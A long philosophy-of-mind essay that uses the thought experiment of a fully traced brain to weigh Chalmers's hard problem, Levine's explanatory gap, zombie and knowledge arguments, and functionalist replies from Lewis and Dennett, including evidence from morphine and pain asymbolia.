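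This falls short of simulating a whole worm. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) still lists the lack of complete biological data for checking models as a central barrier to simulating large nervous systems. The thought experiment removes this barrier for Ana by assuming a complete scan, but it does not remove the difficulty Jonas and Kording had, because they also had complete data.

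### Does a neuron-by-neuron account miss any causes?

Grasso and Albantakis use simulated "frogs" to argue against causal reductionism. On this view, if the investigators know what made each of Ana's neurons fire, they also know all the causes of her resentment. The view seems plausible because, once the firing of every neuron has a cause, nothing else seems to need one.

The frogs eat two kinds of small bug, left-bugs and right-bugs. They have to escape super-bugs, each made of a left-bug and a right-bug joined at the tail. One species has three central neurons, one each for left-bugs, right-bugs and super-bugs. Another species has only the left and right neurons. When a super-bug appears, both fire, and the frog jumps over it. If we list what made each neuron fire, we list the left half of the super-bug for the left neuron and the right half for the right neuron. The super-bug as a whole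 is not on the list, even though this species detects and escapes super-bugs as reliably as the other.

Now put two half-frogs side by side, one with only a left neuron and one with only a right neuron. Faced with a super-bug, each leaps to its own side, and both escape by luck. The list of causes is the same as before, although this pair has no super-bug detector. To tell the cases apart, Grasso and Albantakis calculate what happens if they cut the two neurons' connections so that the neurons work independently. In the two-neuron frog, the cut makes a difference:

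$$p(S = 101 \mid C_L C_R = 11) > p_{cut}(S = 101 \mid C_L C_R = 11)$$

Here S = 101 means that the left and right sensors are on and the middle one is off, the pattern a super-bug produces, and C_L C_R = 11 means that both neurons fired. Their joint firing is stronger evidence of a super-bug than the firing of two independent neurons would be. For the half-frogs, the two probabilities are equal. Grasso and Albantakis conclude that in the two-neuron frog the pair is a mechanism with a cause of its own. Their method comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness according to which simulations on ordinary computers have no experience, but their argument about the frogs concerns only causes.

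They accept that anyone who knows how each neuron works can predict everything the frog does, but they deny that prediction establishes what caused what.

In *Integrated Information is not Causation*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2023) replies that reductionists never claimed that neurons act in isolation. Their account includes both the basic units and the actual interactions between them. The two-neuron frog and the pair of half-frogs differ in those interactions, so a reductionist can tell them apart without counting the pair of neurons as an additional cause. Sánchez-Cañizares is not a reductionist himself. He thinks that explaining why matter has a particular organisation requires something like Aristotle's notion of form.

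This reply seems sufficient to defend the claim that there are no extra causes. Anyone who gives it also accepts that a list of separate firings is not enough. Ana's belief that the man meant to kick her is probably a joint state of many neurons, so a log with one entry per neuron has no entry for it. An explanation of her resentment has to mention that belief, whether it is a further cause or a convenient name for neurons interacting.

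### Investigators who understand everything in the log

If investigators who have only the log cannot find the hurt in it, that is little evidence that the hurt cannot be explained. They cannot find Ana's belief that he meant the kick either, and hardly anyone thinks that belief is beyond explanation.

So from here on, the investigators have the log and also understand it at every level. They know which problem Ana's brain solves when it keeps track of who has wronged her, the procedure it follows, and how her neurons carry out that procedure. They can name the smallest change that would turn "I still resent him" into "I'd forgotten all about it", and explain why that change wouldn't affect the wince. They know what each neuron does and how the neurons interact, so they have whatever either side of the dispute about the frogs would ask for. If they can still ask why the kick hurt, the reason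 can't be that they lack data or don't understand the data they have.

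## Why would Chalmers say that experience is still unexplained?

Chalmers would agree that the investigators have explained how Ana's brain produces a wince, a memory and a grudge. But he would say that this kind of explanation cannot also explain why the kick hurt, however much detail they add.

He gave the argument in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* and filled in its middle steps in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002). Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

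1. Physical accounts describe structure and dynamics, which means the arrangement of things in space and time and the way that arrangement changes.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only further facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Such facts are enough to explain any function, because explaining a function just means showing what performs it.
4. Hurting is not the performance of a function.
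5. So the trace does not explain why the kick hurt.

The investigators can explain Ana's wince from the trace. It includes the positions of nerves and muscles and the rules by which one sets off the next, and from these they can deduce that her leg jerks back. Someone who replied, "You've explained why her leg jerked away from his shoe, but not why she withdrew it," would have misunderstood the word "withdrew". Chalmers says that a person makes the same kind of mistake if they accept that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still ask what makes it a gene.

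Ana's memory works the same way. Remembering the kick, at least in the sense her friend cares about, means that it changed her in a way that affects what she later says and does, and the trace accounts for that change.

The trace explains part of Ana's resentment, namely her belief that the man meant it and her inclination to avoid him. But Chalmers counts the felt quality of an emotion as experience, and in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he allows that any mental concept with an element of experience will leave a partial gap in the explanation. If part of resenting someone is feeling bitter, the trace doesn't explain that feeling.

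Pain has functions too, such as keeping Ana off the injured leg, and the investigators can explain all of them. They can still ask why she felt anything while her brain performed them. According to Chalmers, they can ask this without misunderstanding what any word means, and they won't find the answer in the trace.

### Why more detail would not help

Physicists characterise an electron by properties such as position, mass and charge, and they characterise mass in turn by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. The equation that drives Ana's simulated neurons similarly relates a voltage to a current and gives the rate at which the voltage changes. Chalmers expects future physics to be no different, since relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and new laws of change.

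Deductions from such facts can be surprising. Hardly anyone would guess from a list of particles that some arrangements reproduce. But reproduction is a complicated pattern of movement, so it is the sort of thing that could follow from simpler movements.

In 1995 Chalmers applied the argument to the leading theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that consciousness depends on neurons firing in a shared rhythm, 35 to 75 times a second, which might bind separate pieces of information about one object. Suppose the investigators find that rhythm in Ana's brain just after the kick, linking the place on her shin to the sight of the man's shoe. That would explain how she connects the two, but not why connecting them should hurt. Bernard Baars had proposed that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Broadcasting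 would explain why Ana can talk about the kick, remember it and plan around it, but one could still ask why the kick should feel like anything. Chalmers raises the same objection to explanations based on chaos theory, quantum mechanics or future neurophysiology, and he does not expect anyone to find "a phenomenal glow inside a neuron".

Someone might object that the trace explains how Ana's brain represents damage to her shin, and that being in pain is just representing damage in a certain way. Chalmers replies that "represent" has two meanings. It can mean that her brain responds to the damage and produces suitable behaviour, which follows from the trace but does not imply that she feels pain. It can also mean that she has an experience as of damage. That includes the pain, but it does not follow from the trace. He thinks any other concept used to link the trace to the pain, such as "perception"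 or "information", will have the same ambiguity.

Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have found a technical problem with the claim that nothing about experience follows from structure. Chalmers counts facts about space as structural, but he also defines spatial words by the experiences that things in space cause. If "a metre long" means something like "of the length that causes experiences of a metre", then facts about the length of Ana's leg imply something about experience. In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, Roelofs argues that a small change to the premise avoids this problem, and that there are independent reasons for making it. Even if the objection succeeded, it would not give the investigators a way to deduce a pain from a trace.

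The claim that hurting is not a function matters much more. Someone who thinks that pain is nothing beyond its functional role will reject the argument at this step. Chalmers tries to show that pain is unlike cases in which people wrongly thought that science had left something out. Vitalists, who believed that living things needed a vital spirit, doubted that physical mechanisms could carry out growth and reproduction. They lost their reason for doubt once biologists found mechanisms that could. By contrast, someone can ask why the kick hurt without doubting that neurons can make Ana wince and complain.

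In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers also argues from vagueness. Whether bacteria learn depends partly on how we choose to use the word "learn", and he thinks every functional concept has borderline cases like this. But he holds that whether a mouse feels anything, however faintly, does not depend on such a choice, so he infers that experience is not a functional concept. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that experience has no borderline cases, and someone waking from an anaesthetic seems to be one.

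Chalmers concedes that the dispute usually rests on an intuition that there is something further to explain. He thinks people get this intuition from something like observing their own experience rather than from an argument. So the five steps are unlikely to persuade a reader who lacks the intuition, but they can show a reader who has it why a longer trace would not help.

### What the trace would have to do

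Chalmers needs a standard for explanation before he can say that the trace fails to explain the pain. In *The Conscious Mind*, that standard is entailment. Lower-level facts explain a higher-level fact if an ideal reasoner who knew all the lower-level facts and had the relevant concepts could work out the higher-level fact from them.

We call something liquid if, roughly, it flows and takes the shape of its container without changing much in volume. Someone who knows the positions of the molecules in a glass of water and the forces between them can calculate that they stay close together but slide past one another, so the water will flow and settle into the glass. It would then make no sense to say that the molecules might do all of this without the water being liquid.

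Chalmers gives the example of a man carrying an umbrella. A being that knew only the facts about particles could simulate the scene in its head. It would find an upright creature on two long legs, holding a device that keeps drops of water off him. If it doubted that the device was an umbrella, it could check that the device folds, that it was hanging on a stand that morning, and that it was made in a factory with others like it. Enough checks of this kind would eventually remove all doubt.

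Few everyday words have exact definitions, so one might worry that hardly anything would meet this standard. Chalmers answers with a curve:

$$2x^2 + 3y^2 = 1$$

Nobody has a perfect definition of "round", but anyone who has the concept can plot the equation of a slightly flattened circle and see that the curve is round.

The investigators worked hard to find out which events in Ana's log mattered, but Chalmers would not require this of an explanation. He accepts that an explanation of learning in terms of molecules might be a jumble of details that enlightens nobody, as long as it shows that nothing extra is going on. He argues that a physical account of experience fails even this lenient test.

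The standard may also be too strict. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that not even facts about water follow from microphysics by reasoning alone. If they are right, pain is not special in failing to follow from physical facts. Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson have replied that the reasoner needs only to grasp the concept of water, not to have an explicit analysis of it. Whoever is right about water, pain still seems different. Someone who had followed every molecule in the glass would hardly ask whether the water was really liquid, but plenty of people who had followed every neuron in Ana's brain would still ask why it hurt.

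Suppose the ideal reasoner had never had an experience and knew only the physical facts. It would find an organism that says "It hurt" and many others that say similar things. Chalmers thinks this would be weak evidence of experience, and that the reasoner might most naturally conclude that there was none, "just a lot of talk". Ana's friend takes the same words as a sign of pain, but she has been in pain herself, so her confidence depends partly on her own experience and not only on the trace.

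### Levine's explanatory gap

Chalmers took the phrase "explanatory gap" from the philosopher Joseph Levine, who used it for a more modest claim. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are the slow fibres in Ana's leg, but philosophers use "the firing of C-fibres" as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain. Levine's point does not depend on which state that is.

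Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by what it did, such as making mercury expand in a thermometer. Once physicists showed how moving molecules do these things, there was nothing more to understand about heat, apart from how it feels to us. The statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres also explains a lot, since it identifies the mechanism by which pain protects the body. But Levine says that our concept of pain includes how it feels as well as what it does, and nothing about C-fibres makes them fit that feeling better than some other feeling.

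Chalmers anticipates the reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. It does not bother him that, as far as he knows, physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic. But gravity is everywhere, whereas experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems such as brains. It would be odd for a fact with no deeper explanation to appear only in such systems when everything else about them follows from simpler things.

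Levine also argues that if we met aliens whose nerves were hydraulic pipes with valves, we could not tell whether they were in pain, even if they behaved as we do when someone kicks them. If we understood why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could check whether the valves had the property responsible. Since we do not, our evidence fits two hypotheses equally well: that pain is the firing of C-fibres, and that pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves.

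This argument concerns what we can understand. Levine denies that it refutes physicalism, because pain might be a physical state even if nobody can see why that state should hurt. He also admits a weakness in his claim, which is that he has no theory of what makes something intelligible or of when it is reasonable to stop asking for more explanation. A critic could say that people feel the gap only because they expect too much of explanations.

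### An investigator who has never been in pain

Jackson's 1982 story about Mary is the best-known attempt to show that the gap is more than a feeling. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Chalmers mentions a real scientist in a similar position, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian who studied the physiology of colour vision although his own eyes had no working colour receptors.

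Suppose that one of the investigators who compiled Ana's trace has never felt pain, as is true of a few people from birth. She understands the trace better than anyone. She can say how much worse Ana would have felt, judging by what Ana would have said, if the man had worn boots. Then a doctor repairs her nerves, and somebody kicks her on the shin. It is natural to imagine her thinking, "So that's what it was like for Ana." The argument is short:

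1. Before the kick, the investigator knew all the physical facts about Ana's pain.
2. She did not know what the pain was like.
3. So the physical facts do not entail what the pain was like.

This example makes the claim about entailment vivid, but it shows less than it seems to. The investigator has presumably felt sad, itchy and cold, so she may have known that Ana was having some unpleasant experience and lacked only the knowledge of what this kind of unpleasantness is like. Chalmers notes that someone could in principle hold that physical facts explain why there is experience at all but not why a particular experience has the character it has. The investigator's surprise is no evidence against that position.

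Many physicalists reply that she already knew about the physical state that is Ana's pain, and that the kick only gives her a new way to think of it, as "that feeling". This may rescue physicalism, but in making this reply they concede that she could not have worked out her new knowledge from the trace.

In the view of David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, the kick gives the investigator the ability to recognise, remember and imagine pain, but no new fact. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability when they first ride one, but we wouldn't conclude that the books left out a fact. If they are right, the trace may contain every fact about the pain, even though reading it doesn't give the investigator the ability to imagine the pain.

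Chalmers answers that she seems to discover something about how the world is. It also may be possible to have the knowledge without the ability. Suppose her memory is so poor that an hour later she can neither imagine the pain nor recognise another like it. She still seems to have known what it was like while it lasted. A defender of the ability reply can say that she had the abilities briefly, but that sounds like an attempt to save the theory.

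The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacks the other premise. He thinks people underestimate what it would mean to know *all* the physical facts. His essay *What RoboMary Knows* replaces Mary with a robot that has black-and-white cameras. In the hardest version, her designers have also locked her colour system so that she cannot put it into the state that seeing red would produce. RoboMary builds a complete model of herself without the lock, shows it a ripe tomato, and records everything that changes in it. She then adjusts the rest of her own system to match. This puts her in the state that seeing red would have left her in, although she has never been in the state of seeing red. Dennett says that she knows what it is like, and that colour cameras would not surprise her.

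The investigator could likewise use the trace to work out every lasting effect of the pain on Ana, including Ana's ability to recognise and imagine it, and then produce the same effects in her own brain. After that, a kick on the shin might feel just as she expected.

Dennett's story is a good reason to think that physical knowledge might *lead* someone to know what pain is like. It is less clear that it bears on whether the physical facts entail what pain is like. Chalmers had already allowed that Mary might find out about red by manipulating her brain, and said that this would not be the same as deducing it. Dennett can reply that a robot does all its thinking by changing its own states, so it is arbitrary to forbid these particular changes. But the investigator has to copy the effects of a pain into herself, whereas someone can follow a proof about triangles without becoming triangular.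 If she understood the trace completely but left her brain alone, she would still seem not to know what the pain is like.

Jackson took the story to show that physicalism is false, though he later changed his mind. That conclusion needs a further step, which Chalmers takes with an argument about zombies.

### From an unexplained pain to a non-physical one

Let P be all the physical truths about the universe, and let Q be "the kick hurt". The argument needs Q to be true, so it is best to think here of the living Ana, whose pain nobody doubts. In its simplest form it has three premises:

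1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, physicalism is false.

If P is true and Q is false, Ana has the same brain, limps in the same way and says "It hurt", but she felt no pain. She need not be a full zombie, with no experience. Chalmers points out in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that a tiny difference in experience would be enough, for example if a physical duplicate's throb were slightly duller than Ana's for one moment.

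The third premise is the least controversial. If physicalism is true, the physical facts settle everything else. Chalmers uses an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God creates the world by fixing the physical facts. If a world could have had all those facts and no pain, God had to do something more to make the kick hurt.

"Conceivable" has to mean more than "easy to imagine". Goldbach's conjecture says every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. No one has proved or disproved it, so people can suppose it is true or suppose it is false, but one of these is impossible. Chalmers therefore asks whether a statement is ideally conceivable, meaning that even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out.

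Chalmers thinks that even a perfect reasoner would find no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, because a contradiction would require some link between the concepts of physics, which concern structure and dynamics, and the concept of pain. The only plausible link he can find is that pain is a functional concept, and he has already rejected that. So the zombie argument depends on the claim that hurting is not a function, just as the five-step argument does, and offers no independent support for it.

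### What water has to do with it

The step from conceivable to possible faces a well-known objection. Before anyone knew any chemistry, it was conceivable that water was not H₂O, and reasoning alone could not have ruled it out. But if water is H₂O, then according to Kripke it could not have been anything else, so something can apparently be conceivable without being possible.

Chalmers responds to this with two-dimensional semantics, a method that separates two ways of thinking about a possible world. In one possible world, for example, the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is XYZ, a chemical other than H₂O. If that world turns out to be our own, we should say that water is XYZ. But if our world is as chemists describe it, and the XYZ world is only a way things might have been, we should say that the XYZ world contains no water, only something that looks and tastes like it.

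So when people conceive that water is not H₂O, they have in mind a world that really is possible, but "water is not H₂O" correctly describes that world only if it turns out to be ours. Chalmers proposes more generally that for any ideally conceivable statement, some possible world would make the statement true if that world turned out to be ours.

Chalmers thinks that whether a world contains pain doesn't depend on whether we suppose that world is ours or treat it as an alternative to ours. This is because anything that feels just like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can look just like water without being water. So if a world lacks pain when we suppose it is ours, it also lacks pain when we treat it as an alternative. A physicalist therefore cannot say that the zombie world really contains pain under another description.

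We identify mass by what it does, but "mass" may name whatever property actually does those things in our world. If so, a world in which some other property resisted acceleration and attracted bodies in the same way would look the same to any physicist but, strictly speaking, contain no mass. When we imagine Ana's zombie, we may therefore be keeping the structure of her brain but changing its underlying properties without noticing. If the hidden nature of mass and charge gives rise to experience, a world with real mass and charge would have to contain Ana's pain.

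Philosophers call this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, who held that physics describes the relations between things and not their inner nature. Chalmers accepts that his argument cannot exclude it, so the full version makes an exception:

1. P without Q is ideally conceivable.
2. If so, some possible world would make "P without Q" true if it turned out to be ours.
3. If there is such a world, then either P could have been true without Q, or Russellian monism is true.
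4. If P could have been true without Q, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Chalmers says that Russellian monism is arguably a kind of physicalism, though one that many physicalists would not want. Whether or not it counts as physicalism, it does not help the investigators, because the trace contains only what mass, charge and voltage do.

### Accepting the gap without giving up physicalism

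The most contested premise is that whatever a perfect reasoner could conceive is possible. A physicalist can say that Ana's pain is a process in her brain, that the process could not have occurred without the pain, and that no amount of reasoning would reveal this. Chalmers objects that such a necessity would be unlike any other. He argues that even the fact that water is H₂O follows from a complete physical description of the world, but the link between the brain process and the pain would not. He suspects that people believe in such a necessity mainly to save physicalism. A physicalist might answer that experience is an unusual subject, so we should not be surprised if our concepts of it work in unusual ways.

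We can decide what the trace explains without settling that dispute. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers says that zombies rule out a purely physical explanation of experience even if they are conceivable only in the way that water's not being H₂O is conceivable. Levine accepts a gap in explanation without concluding that physicalism is false. So someone can agree that the trace leaves the hurting unexplained and still believe that everything in the room, and in Ana, was physical.

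Many philosophers seem to hold some combination of this kind. In 2020 David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers for the website PhilPapers. One item was "Hard problem of consciousness (is there one?)", and 62% accepted or leaned towards "yes", against 30% for "no". Another item asked about zombies:

| Answer about zombies | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| "Inconceivable" | 16% |
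| "Conceivable but not metaphysically possible" | 37% |
| "Metaphysically possible" | 24% |

The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or found the question unclear. The respondents to the two questions were not exactly the same, but the difference between 62% and 24% is large enough to suggest that many who believe in a hard problem do not accept that zombies are possible. The question "Is there one?" is also loose, because a philosopher could answer "yes" and mean only that nobody can yet see why a kick should hurt.

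## Is there more to pain than what it does?

Chalmers's argument depends on the claim that hurting is not performing a function, and functionalists deny it. They hold that a mental state is defined by its functional role, so Ana is in pain if she is in a state with the right causes and effects. The trace shows which brain state has them. If functionalists are right, someone who understands the trace already knows why the kick hurt.

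### Defining pain by its causes and effects

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong described a mental state as a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" and, in some cases, apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, worked a similar idea into an exact definition. He suggested collecting the platitudes about the mind that everyone knows, and treating them as a theory that gives mental words their meaning. For Ana's pain, the platitudes might include these:

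- A blow to the body, such as a kick on the shin, tends to cause pain.
- Pain makes people wince, cry out and pull away.
- It draws their attention to the injured place and makes it hard to think about anything else.
- It distresses them, so that they want it to stop and will give up other things to stop it.
- It leaves a memory, and makes them wary of whatever hurt them.
- If they believe that someone hurt them on purpose, it tends to make them resent that person.
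- It makes them judge that they are in pain, and say so.

This looks circular because the list explains pain partly by resentment and belief, which are also mental states. Lewis answers this objection with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and that X met Z in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, but they learn from the story what X, Y and Z did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who fit the story, then they are X, Y and Z.

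Mental words can work in the same way. Let T[x, y, z] be the whole list of platitudes, with x in place of "pain", y in place of "the belief that he meant it" and z in place of "resentment". The definition is then:

$$\langle \text{pain},\ \text{belief},\ \text{resentment} \rangle = \text{the only } \langle x, y, z \rangle \text{ such that } T[x, y, z]$$

A full version would need more variables, for attention, distress and so on. With these added, the right-hand side would mention only kicks, winces, sentences and what causes what. Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes be true.

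With this definition, he can deduce what Ana's pain is:

1. Pain is the state that occupies a certain causal role.
2. In Ana, a certain neural state occupies that role.
3. So Ana's pain is that neural state.

The first premise comes from the meaning of "pain" and the second from the trace. Nobody has to add a law that connects the neural state with pain, so there is no gap of the kind Levine described.

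In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) answers the obvious complaint that this leaves out how pain feels. He replies that functionalists deny none of the facts the critic has in mind. Pain is a feeling, and part of its role is to make people judge that they are in pain and recognise pain when it returns. In the paper itself, he says that nobody could tell whether a state is pain while ignoring how it feels, just as nobody could tell whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors.

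The argument depends on the first premise, which Lewis calls an untested working hypothesis. His evidence is that the platitudes sound true by definition. "Pain makes people want it to stop" does sound more like part of what we mean by pain than like a discovery about it. But that shows only that pain's role is part of the concept. Levine agrees, and says the concept also includes how pain feels.

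### Dennett's pain program

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978; also a chapter of *Brainstorms*, 1981), Dennett argues with a sceptic who is sure that no computer could be in pain. He starts with an imaginary program that only describes pain. Given the input that an anvil has landed on someone's foot, the program predicts that he will hop about and scream. The sceptic objects that this covers only outward behaviour, so Dennett adds a racing heart, distraction and a lasting memory to the description. The sceptic says that the pain itself is still missing, so Dennett adds descriptions of that too, from a dull throb to stabbing anguish. When the sceptic complains that nothing in the computer hurts, Dennett agrees, and compares the program to a simulation of a hurricane, which doesn't create low air pressure inside the computer.

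Dennett then uses the program to control a robot. Instead of printing that someone trembles, the program now makes the robot shake with a flywheel. Instead of describing a dull throb, it turns on a light labelled "dull throb" at the right times, and the light has the right effects. The sceptic objects that a light is not a throb. Dennett answers that the sceptic had let the robot use a typewriter for a voice, even though typing isn't talking. This answer is a little hasty, because typing can do what talking does, but the sceptic doubts that there is nothing more to a throb than what it does.

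Dennett takes the sceptic to want real pain, made artificially, as the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made real urea in 1828. To find out what that would involve, he draws a diagram of the human pain system, using the physiology of the time. Signals take two main routes through the brain. Older, lower regions make pain something we want to escape, while a route through the thalamus to the cortex lets us locate and describe it. The diagram accounts for a strange variety of drug effects:

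| Drug | What it does | What patients say |
|---|---|---|
| Novocain | Stops nerve signals where the doctor injects it | They feel nothing there |
| Aspirin | Counteracts a chemical that keeps nociceptors firing | The pain is weaker or gone |
| Morphine, after pain has begun | Acts mostly on the older route | The pain is as intense as ever, but they no longer mind it |
| Curare | Paralyses the muscles | Afterwards, that they felt everything |

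In the 1940s, some doctors operated on patients using only curare, which they mistook for a general anaesthetic. The patients lay still, then complained bitterly that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most were infants and small children, until another doctor took curare himself in a careful test and confirmed their account. Dennett imagines combining curare with a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. Patients would neither move during surgery nor complain afterwards, but most of us would still refuse the mixture.

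Curare paralyses people without dulling their pain, which is a serious problem for anyone who equates pain with behaviour. Functionalists, who define pain by what it does, have little trouble with this because most of what pain does happens inside the brain. If Ana were paralysed, the kick would still seize her attention and make her desperate for the pain to stop, and her investigators could find both effects in the trace.

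Morphine is a harder case. Dennett's diagram can explain why a patient says that his pain is intense but does not bother him, but we can't tell from it whether he has a pain that he doesn't mind, or has no pain and some peculiar beliefs. No box in the diagram is labelled "pain", and Dennett doubts that adding one would help. If the new box only passed signals from the brain's perceptual systems to its reactions, it would add nothing to the arrows already there. If it held something terrible, such as a little man who beats another with chains whenever a light comes on, the pain would belong to the man being beaten, not to the patient.

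He concludes that the ordinary concept of pain is inconsistent. Many people would accept both of these claims:

1. If you believe you are in pain, you are in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.

Together, the two claims imply that anyone who believes she is in pain is going through something awful. Yet people on morphine seem to believe they are in pain, and their experience is not awful. We could keep both claims by denying that these patients believe what they sincerely say, but then we could no longer trust people to tell us what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes another tension, between thinking of a pain as something in the shin and thinking of it as an experience.

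Dennett would give up the first claim, along with the search for any essential features of pain, and let brain scientists identify whatever states normally produce pain's usual effects. This also explains his title. If our intuitions about pain contradict one another, no theory can respect them all, so no robot could be built to fit the true theory of pain. But by the same reasoning no human has ever been in pain, which is absurd, so the problem is with our concept of pain rather than with computers.

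This conclusion weakens Chalmers's case without refuting it. He relies on an intuition that hurting is more than a function, and the morphine patients show that our intuitions about pain are unreliable. However, he could drop the word "pain" and ask why a patient on morphine still feels anything.

### Pain asymbolia

Morphine is a poor test case because its effects wear off and the people reporting them are, as Duval and Klein (2025) put it in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, "very, very high on morphine". Pain asymbolia, in which people seem to recognise a pain but do not mind it, lasts longer and usually results from brain damage around the insula.

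In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007), Nikola Grahek took pain asymbolia to show that pain has two components. One is sensory and lets us identify and locate the injury. The other makes pain unpleasant and moves us to do something about it. He thought that people with asymbolia have only the first. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, so the abnormality lies in how they relate to their pain.

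A third view is that people with pain asymbolia may not be in pain. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2024) argue that the clinical evidence is too thin and ambiguous to support the usual reading, that these patients have one component of pain without the other. Grahek cites only six papers, each about a small number of patients. Two patients in a 1948 report said repeatedly that a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Some of the others had aphasia, which makes questions hard to understand. Griffith and Kind also argue that the usual reading contradicts itself, because if pain consists of two components, a state with only one of them is not pain.

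Duval and Klein accept that the reports are rare and ambiguous, but they think most of the patients described pain in at least some tests. A few who never did may have had a different condition. They avoid the contradiction by treating pain as a cluster of features that usually go together. Pain can lack one of these features, just as a person on dialysis can have no kidneys and still be human. Lewis's definition can accommodate asymbolia in much the same way, since it requires only most of the platitudes to hold. He also allowed that a "madman" might be in pain even if his pain only made him snap his fingers and think about mathematics, as long as he was in the state that plays pain's usual role in other people.

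So asymbolia is evidence against a definition on which pain must always distress the person who has it. It is much weaker evidence that feeling can vary independently of function. A person with asymbolia differs from Ana in how her pain feels or in her attitude to it, but her pain also has different effects, because it doesn't distress her or make her protect herself. If Grahek is right, she has lost part of the feeling along with part of the role. To show that feeling can change while function stays the same, we would need someone whose brain did everything Ana's does while she felt something else or nothing. No clinic could identify such a patient, because she would say exactly what Ana says.

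### The comparison with life

Functionalists often compare experience with life. In the 1890s, the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. He argued that no machine could do this, because half a machine cannot turn itself into a whole one, and he later concluded that something non-physical guides an embryo's growth. Biologists now know much about how the cells of an embryo signal to one another and switch genes on and off. They can explain growth, repair and reproduction without anything non-physical, and hardly anyone thinks being alive is a further fact they have yet to explain.

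Driesch's doubt was about what a mechanism could do, and Chalmers sees this as the difference between vitalists like Driesch and people who ask why the kick hurt. Chalmers also notes that vitalists introduced the vital force to explain something else, so they could drop it once they had a better explanation. Experience is the thing we want to explain, not a hypothesis introduced to explain something else.

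Dennett answered by imagining a more stubborn vitalist, who accepts the whole biological account of growth, repair and reproduction but calls these the easy problems of life. He says he can conceive of something that does all of this and still isn't alive. We would think he had failed to see that these explanations together explain life, not that he had discovered a hard problem. Dennett thinks people who ask what the trace leaves out make the same mistake.

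The invented vitalist shows that someone can grant every function, feel sure that something is missing, and be wrong. This doesn't show that Chalmers is wrong, because the vitalist can only repeat the word "alive" when asked what the biologists have missed, whereas Ana can point to the throb in her shin. A functionalist will say that noticing and reporting the throb are also things her brain does.

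### What it takes to imagine a zombie

Dennett makes a similar objection to the zombie argument. He thinks people who claim to imagine zombies underestimate the task. They picture something that looks like Ana and screams when kicked, add that there is nothing going on inside, and stop. But a zombie Ana has to share everything in the trace. The kick has to interrupt her thoughts and make her frantic for relief. She has to compare it with the time she broke her wrist, dread meeting the man again, lie awake over it, and conclude that no description could convey how bad it was. Dennett compares removing experience from all this to removing someone's health while leaving every organ and bodily power in perfect order.

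In the 1978 essay, Dennett considers someone who has all the causes and effects of pain but supposedly lacks some further ingredient that makes pain real. This person believes he is in pain, can be broken by torture, and gladly takes aspirin. Dennett says he would not want to tell this person that he is lucky not to be in real pain.

The charge is fair against anyone who relies on a quick mental picture, but Chalmers rests his case on the claim that the concept of pain is not functional. To answer him, Dennett would have to show that the concept is functional or find some other contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Dennett does have a good point about evidence. Only someone who had understood the whole trace could report whether a zombie still seemed conceivable, and nobody has ever done that.

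### Inverted Ana

The philosopher Philip Goff, writing in Scientific American, asks readers to imagine "pain-pleasure inverts", who behave just as we do but feel pleasure where we feel pain, and pain where we feel pleasure. An inverted Ana would feel pleasure when kicked, and the pleasure would make her wince and pull her leg back. The next day she would remember the pleasure, say "It hurt, and I still resent him," and cross the road to avoid feeling that pleasure again. Meals would cause her intense pain, and the pain would make her ask for more food.

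Many people who can accept zombies find inverts absurd. Goff argues that these two positions are inconsistent. If feeling and function are separate enough for a creature to have all of our functions and no feelings, they should also be separate enough for it to have our functions and the wrong feelings. Anyone who thinks inverts make no sense should therefore reject the division between the easy problems and the hard problem, as Dennett did.

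It may be consistent to accept that zombies are possible and deny that inverts are. Perhaps an unpleasant feeling by its nature inclines the person who has it to avoid its cause, although something can avoid a kick without feeling anything. That would rule out inverted Ana, whose pleasure drives her away, but not a zombie, who has no pleasure or pain to conflict with her behaviour. The medical cases fit this suggestion reasonably well. On Grahek's reading of asymbolia, patients keep the sensory part of pain but lose both its unpleasantness and the urge to avoid it. If the suggestion is right, part of a functional role is essential to some feelings. Chalmers could then no longer treat hurting as wholly separate from what it does, though he could still say that there is more to hurting than that.

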